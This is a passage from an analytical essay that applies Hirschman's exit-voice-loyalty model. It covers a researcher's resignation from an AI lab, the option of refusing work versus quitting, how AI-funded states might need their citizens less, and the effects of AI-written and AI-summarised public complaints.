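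On Hirschman's original "hydraulic" view, the loss of a critic should have left less pressure for voice inside the company. He had to revise that view after exit and voice rose together in East Germany in 1989. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) credits Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, with pointing out that these events contradicted Hirschman's model, so far as it treated exit and voice as rivals. For most of the state's forty years, exit had weakened the opposition at home, as critics left for West Germany or the government pushed them out. In 1989 so many people left at once, and so visibly, that those who remained could no longer treat each departure as a private matter, and citizens who had never thought of leaving went out to protest.

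One of their slogans was "We're staying here". Activists whom Hirschman interviewed in Leipzig in 1992 said it meant that they were staying although they didn't like it, or that the government would not get rid of them. Similarly, Hubinger and Marks agreed with much of what the person leaving had said but stayed.

The main difference is the number of people involved. East Germany was losing its workforce and its government faced crowds too large to arrest, while Anthropic lost one engineer who had been there for four months, and only a few colleagues backed him publicly. In the formal model, L hardly changed. Coxon's exit made it easier, or at least more natural, for others to speak, because the subject was already public and journalists were asking whether he was right. This is an exception to the idea that exit drains voice, but it depended on an enormous audience and on colleagues who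 were willing to answer. Nobody knows how many earlier resignations could have had the same effect but passed unnoticed.

### Loyalty to a mission

If researchers believe that AI may kill everyone, it is puzzling that so many continue to build it. Coxon, quoted in Calcalist, says Anthropic's staff expect nobody else to act responsibly and conclude that they must do the work themselves despite the risk. Pay and shares matter too, particularly as both companies prepare to sell stock to the public. But the belief Coxon describes could keep people in their jobs even if they had no shares.

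Oddly, this reasoning can give an employee more reason to stay when she learns that superintelligence is more dangerous than she thought. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if her company builds it first and 20% if a rival does, and thinks that her work raises her company's chance of being first by one percentage point. Staying then lowers the overall risk by 0.01 × (20% − 10%), or 0.1 percentage points. If she learns that the chances of catastrophe are actually 20% and 40%, staying lowers the risk by 0.2 points, twice as much as before.

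The argument fails if her work also speeds up the race and leaves less time for safety research. If this adds 0.3 points to the risk no matter who wins, she should leave in both cases. She can't measure any of these quantities, and she works with people who have already decided to stay. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Exaggerating the danger from a rival raises the 20% figure in the example and makes staying look better than it is.

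Hirschman saw something similar in the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Drawing on an essay by James Thomson, a former official, he described how the Johnson administration tamed its doubters by giving them a recognised role as in-house critics. A doubter could say what he thought and ease his conscience, while his colleagues learned to predict his objections and discount them. Since everybody knew he would not resign, he had also given up his best means of pressure.

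Hirschman reluctantly allowed that staying may be useful when a state can do harm on the scale of nuclear war, because some doubters will still be in office when the crisis comes. He suspected that too many officials were willing to wait for that moment and too few were willing to leave. Safety researchers at a frontier lab can defend staying in the same way, since they might be the only people able to recognise a dangerous model and persuade managers to stop. This defence holds only if they would object at that point and managers would listen.

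Hirschman's loyal member stays to try to fix an organisation that is getting worse. An employee who is loyal to a mission may think her company is behaving about as well as it can and that the danger comes from its competitors. She has little reason to complain to her managers, because they agree with her. She wants the company to win, and criticism that damages it could help a rival she trusts less.

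The evidence on whether this produces voice or silence is mixed. Until Coxon left, most public criticism by departing researchers had concerned OpenAI, and he wrote that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than in public. But Anthropic had the largest share of staff signing "Pacing the Frontier", though its management supported the statement. Hubinger and Marks spoke very frankly, though it took a colleague's resignation to prompt their replies. Neither demanded in his reply that Anthropic stop, and Hubinger said he thought the company was trying its best. Their loyalty seems to have left them free to describe the danger to the public but given them little reason to confront their employer about it.

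### Quitting or refusing the work

After Coxon resigned, people who worry about AI argued over whether he had chosen the best form of protest. One side proposed that researchers stay, openly refuse work they consider harmful, and leave it to the company to fire them. A lab that fired a respected researcher for refusing dangerous work would get worse headlines than one whose researcher had resigned. It would also lose the trust of colleagues who had joined because they thought the leadership was sincere. Managers might negotiate to avoid this.

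The proposal also answers a standard objection to resigning. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) distinguishes "breaking" with an institution, for example by resigning, from "binding", which means trying to influence colleagues from inside. It warns that an official who resigns may be replaced by someone more willing to carry out orders. A researcher who stays and refuses keeps such a person out of the post, at least for a while.

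Critics replied that a lab would not be foolish enough to fire her outright. It could move her to a harmless job, wait for her to make a mistake, and then dismiss her for a reason that looked fair. She would lose control over the timing and the story, both of which she could choose if she resigned. Outsiders can also verify a resignation more easily than a promise to stay and do no harmful work. Someone who makes that promise may keep finding reasons to stretch it, particularly when it is unclear which tasks are harmful. One researcher reported refusing to work on capabilities at OpenAI from the first day without being punished, but credited an unusually relaxed manager and a company culture that has since changed.

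The critics' prediction closely resembles Hirschman's account of Washington, where the administration kept its doubters and made them harmless. Neither side could point to a public case in which a senior researcher had openly refused a frontier lab, so it remains a prediction. Coxon's large audience made quitting look better than it had a week earlier, but no previous resignation had reached nearly as many people.

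Research on governments offers some indirect evidence. *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (Pinckney and Trilling, 2025) studied a random sample of periods in which democracies were eroding. It examined what people inside a government's "pillars of support" (the institutions it relies on) did after turning against it. Noncooperation, such as refusing to carry out a task, was particularly successful. A summary of the data that circulated among AI safety advocates gives success rates of 67% for noncooperation and 33% for verbal protest. Activists trying to win over people inside these institutions did best with quiet diplomacy and personal relationships.

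Refusing did better than speaking out in these figures, but the sample is small and the data show only a correlation. People may be more willing to refuse orders when a government is already weak, in which case refusal would not cause much of the success that accompanies it. Quitting with a public statement also combines speech with a withdrawal of labour, so neither figure applies directly to it.

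The comparison between a lab and a government is also doubtful. Some people objected that opponents of a regime have to fear violence, which lab employees do not, but the study concerns elected governments, and many of the people who turned against them mainly risked their careers and friendships. A more serious difference is that a lab can work around a refusal more easily. If a country's judges or election officials refuse to approve an unlawful order, the government may have nobody else with the authority to do it, but if one engineer refuses to run an experiment, a colleague or an AI agent can often run it instead. Refusal would put far more pressure on a lab if it came from a whole team, or from someone who has to approve a model before its release.

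## Citizens of AI-rich states: leaving, leverage and AI-mediated voice

### Who can leave a state

Hirschman's framework applies less well to states because exit is far harder for most citizens than for customers or employees. A citizen who gives up on her country needs another country to admit her, money for the move and often a new language, whereas a researcher who resigns from a lab can usually find another employer.

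Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, argued that a state can hardly exist where leaving is easy. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who thought their chief too demanding, or bad at finding food, joined another band. Because people could settle quarrels by leaving, no central authority developed to settle them. Some economists admired the modern equivalent, "voting with one's feet", as more efficient than politics, but Hirschman objected that it is far easier for people with money.

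Money moves even more easily. In the eighteenth century, merchants could send wealth abroad without a trace by using bills of exchange, which were written orders to pay. Montesquieu welcomed them because rulers could no longer seize that wealth at will. Adam Smith pointed out that a landowner has to stay where his land is, whereas the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world". By the 1970s Hirschman thought this useful restraint on rulers had become an obstacle to reform, because the rich could move their money abroad, or threaten to, when a government planned to tax them or share out the gains from growth. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* adds that owners of capital would have more influence than workers even if a government needed both equally, because the owners' threat to leave is more believable.

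An AI-rich state, meaning one that draws much of its revenue and power from AI, could face the threat of capital flight from a few companies. They cannot move existing data centres, but they can build new ones elsewhere. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a further kind of withdrawal, in which AI companies cut off a country that relies on their models. The paper compares this to a national strike. The power to strike would then pass from workers to the owners of the AI that replaced them. Hirschman expected capital flight to work less well against the largest countries, whose investors have nowhere better to go. If that holds for AI, the United States could tax its AI companies more easily than a small country could.

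### When people do leave

Emigration puts pressure on a government only if the government wants to keep the people who leave. In the nineteenth century, European governments let huge numbers of people leave for America, partly because the emigrants included socialists, anarchists and other critics. Hirschman cites a study of Italy before the First World War which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. But many of these states extended the right to vote in the same period, and he suggested that emigration had made this safer. Exit may have weakened militant protest while allowing more moderate voice.

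Ireland reacted differently in the 1950s, when it was losing about 15 of every 1,000 residents a year, mostly to Britain. People began to call it a dying country, and in 1958 its politicians adopted an economic plan meant to keep people at home. East Germany faced a similar loss and built the Berlin Wall. Both governments acted because they needed their people, but only Ireland tried to make staying more attractive. Irish emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman left open whether the plan or Britain's weaker economy was responsible.

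A state that lived off AI might see emigration much as those nineteenth-century governments did, as a way to have fewer people to support and fewer critics. Someone who left the United States or China could still live with the effects of its AI because, according to Carvalho, AI companies based in Silicon Valley and China could dominate markets everywhere. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect competition to push states in general towards relying on AI, so an emigrant's new country may be changing in the same way as the old one. Emigrants may also find it harder to get into another country, because countries often admit foreigners for their skills and would have less reason to do so if AI could supply those skills.

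### Two ways to lose leverage

AI could therefore lower E, the value of exit in the formal model. But E is already low for most people, and the main risk is that AI will lower L, the value to the government of keeping them. The table shows how the effects of lowering E and L differ. It starts with the earlier example, in which the state has taken something worth 1 from a citizen and complaining itself lowers her payoff by 0.1, then changes E, L or both.

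| The citizen's position | E | L | State gets by giving way | State gets by ignoring her | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can leave and the state needs her | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Complains and wins |
| She cannot leave but the state needs her | −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Stays silent |
| She can leave but the state does not need her | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Leaves without complaining |
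| She cannot leave and the state does not need her | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Stays silent |

In the second row, the state badly wants to keep the citizen but knows that she won't leave. If it ignores her complaint, her payoff is −0.3 if she leaves and −0.1 if she stays, so she stays, and the state keeps both her and what it took. An open border would restore her leverage, as it did for many East Germans in 1989.

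The citizen in the third row can leave, but that gives her no influence over the state. The state knows she will leave if it ignores her complaint, but would ignore it anyway because what it took is worth more to it than she is. She foresees this, so she leaves at once and gets 0.4 instead of the 0.3 she would get by complaining first. Making emigration easier would improve her life abroad without giving her more influence at home. Most citizens of an AI-rich state might end up in the fourth row, with neither kind of leverage.

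This loss can be gradual. The state gives back a benefit it took only if L is larger than the benefit's value, so when L falls from 1.5 to 0.6, a benefit worth 0.5 is still protected but one worth 1 no longer is. On this reasoning, expensive benefits such as university places or generous pensions would be at risk before cheap ones. The citizen in the model can also stand for a group, and L may fall for office workers, for example, long before it falls for nurses.

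### The comparison with oil

Governments have long needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff their offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need may do more than elections to keep states responsive to their citizens. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to grant political rights. If AI did most of the work, taxes on its profits could replace taxes on wages, and the state would lose much of its reason to invest in people or listen to them.

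Their main evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. A ruler who hardly taxes his people does not have to bargain with them, and he can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Clark and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion from their model, in which resource income lowers L. They argue that the share of revenue that comes from resources matters more than the amount of oil a country has. A state with a large AI industry would still depend on its citizens if most of its revenue came from their work.

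Rentier states also differ widely in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers share the money when they have reason to fear a revolt, which would explain why Oman's ruler provided for his people although he did not need their taxes.

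Kulveit and colleagues answer that a ruler who lives off oil still needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may join it. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could reduce that need too, so AI could lower L further than oil does. AI could even reverse the dependence, so that citizens depend on the state, because people who live on state payments have a lot to lose by opposing it.

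This is a forecast, and no state yet lives mainly on AI. In 2022, corporate taxes of every kind supplied only about 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Carvalho also thinks that AI could end the mutual dependence of elites and workers, but he calls this a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what could happen if AI becomes a better substitute for people in almost every role. Economists disagree about how near that is. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), models of which occupations are vulnerable to AI give widely different forecasts.

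### Norway, elections and other protections

Norway is the standard counterexample, since it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Clark and his co-authors point out that its democratic institutions were well established before the money arrived, as they were in Canada, Britain and the United States. They conclude that resource income helps autocrats stay in power but need not bring down an existing democracy. If AI income works the same way, it would do more to secure China's government than to undo democracy in the United States.

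Clark and his co-authors also explain why rulers accept institutions that limit them. A government that needs investors today may not need them in ten years, so investors have little reason to trust its promises and may take their money elsewhere. A parliament that can overrule the government makes those promises more believable. Such institutions are meant to keep working after the government no longer needs the investors. Citizens who expect to lose economic leverage to AI have the same reason to seek binding rules while they still have that leverage.

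The formal model also contains an objection to the comparison with oil. In the model, voting for another party is a form of exit, and political support is part of L. Almost any adult in a democracy can easily switch parties, and a government that needs her vote depends on her even if it collects no tax from her. Pensioners do little taxable work, but parties compete hard for their support. AI revenue therefore cannot make citizens worthless to a government as long as elections decide who governs.

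Elections could continue but decide less. In a December 2025 interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought why anyone would give up political rights that earlier generations had spent decades winning. Hadshar does not expect the United States to take away the vote. She imagines parties choosing their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Candidates would compete to offer the largest payments to people without jobs, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment. Voters could still replace the government, but any government they could choose would need the AI companies more than it needed voters. Hadshar offers this scenario as an illustration. For it to happen, the companies would have to capture the parties, and courts, journalists and rival politicians would have to fail to stop them.

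It is also doubtful that a state's economic dependence on its citizens explains democracy. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments looked after industries that relied on advanced technology and skilled people, and preyed on the rest of the population. East Germany badly needed its workers but gave them no real say for forty years. Dependence was not enough to produce democracy in either country, and Norway's experience suggests that an established democracy can survive with less dependence. But Norway's oil replaced only some of its tax revenue, and the country still needed people to run its courts, count its votes and serve in its army, who could refuse an unlawful order. Its experience therefore doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that had automated much of this work too.

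### When AI writes the complaint

AI may also change voice. AI-mediated voice is political or workplace speech that AI writes, sends, collects or summarises. Hirschman had in mind people who made some effort to complain, by writing a letter, attending a meeting or joining a protest, but AI can let people complain with almost no effort.

In the formal model, this helps the citizen. In the earlier example, where E was 0.95, she left without complaining. If AI cut the cost of complaining from 0.1 to 0.01, complaining would bring her 0.99, so she would stay and complain. Some of the people best placed to leave, like the shippers who gave up on the Nigerian railway, might then complain before leaving. But the government in the model already knows what she wants and whether she would leave, while real officials have to guess, partly from how much trouble people take to complain.

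Suppose a town plans to close its library, and 500 of its 10,000 residents object strongly while the other 9,500 object mildly. When a letter takes an hour to write, 200 strong objectors and 95 mild objectors send one, so about two thirds of the letters come from people who care a lot. When AI writes a letter at the press of a button, 400 strong objectors and 1,900 mild objectors send one. The council now hears from twice as many strong objectors, but they send only about 17% of the letters, and the council can't tell which ones are theirs. A single campaigner could also send thousands of different letters under invented names. If the council responds by ignoring all written comments, it also ignores the people who wrote honestly.

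But effort was never a fair measure of how much people care. A retired lawyer can write a good objection to a council plan in an hour, while someone who works nights and struggles with the language may not find out that the council is asking for opinions. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its user, could tell the night worker about the plan, explain it and help her reply in time. It could do the same for a tenants' group that has no staff and faces a company with a legal department. Hadshar thinks AI tools might also let large numbers of people coordinate faster than ever before, which would ease the collective action problem.

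Whether a complaint sent by an AI agent is a citizen's own depends on how involved she is. If she tells the agent what she wants and checks the letter, the complaint is hers, as it would be if a friend had helped her write it. If the agent infers her opinions from her past behaviour and sends comments she never reads, officials receive a prediction of her views. She also misses the chance to hear other people's arguments and change her mind. An agent owned by a large technology company might represent the company's interests better than hers.

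Officials who receive 2,300 letters will probably use AI to summarise them. A good summary could take every letter into account, whereas a tired official might read only the first fifty. A poor one might report that most people oppose the closure but leave out the one letter explaining that the library is the only place where local children can use a computer. Schoppa values voice partly because it carries this kind of detail. Hadshar expects information to flow so fast that journalists and courts will also have to filter it with AI. Whoever controls the filters could then influence which complaints reach the people in charge.

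Making it easier for citizens to complain also does not raise L. If the state does not need the citizen, as in the third row of the table, it still does better by ignoring her, even if complaining takes her no effort.

### A planned experiment with consultants

A workplace experiment could test whether AI can listen as well as a person can. Tamme and Levin (2026), in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, propose one with about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm. They would randomly assign the consultants to one of three conditions and follow their performance for three to six months.

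| Condition | How the firm would listen |
|---|---|
| Control | No organised way for consultants to raise concerns or ideas |
| Human-led | Surveys and a coach who works with the team |
| AI-led | A weekly conversation with an AI agent |

Tamme and Levin think that voice helps a firm by showing managers what is going wrong and by making employees feel respected. Both usually happen when a manager listens, but AI might gather more useful suggestions while leaving people feeling less heard. To find out, the researchers would count the suggestions that consultants make and the firm carries out, measure well-being with a standard questionnaire, and compare both with performance ratings. In 2025 only about 60% of consultants responded to the firm's existing surveys, and in a sample month only about 19% of surveys contained a written comment.

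The study is a proposal and has no results, so it is not yet evidence that AI listens better or worse than people do. Its results could also be hard to interpret, because the AI condition uses a conversation while the human condition relies partly on surveys. Consultants might prefer the AI only because they would rather talk than fill in a form. The researchers also warn that one system may be better run than the other, and that office politics can affect performance ratings.

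Even clear results would be weak evidence about politics. The firm knows who its consultants are, so nobody can flood it with comments from invented employees. It also profits from good suggestions, whereas a government may already know what people want and refuse because it wants something else. A consultant the firm ignores can look for another job, but most citizens cannot leave their country. Higher well-being among the consultants would not show that they had gained any influence, since a government could use an AI listener to make people feel heard while ignoring everything they told it.
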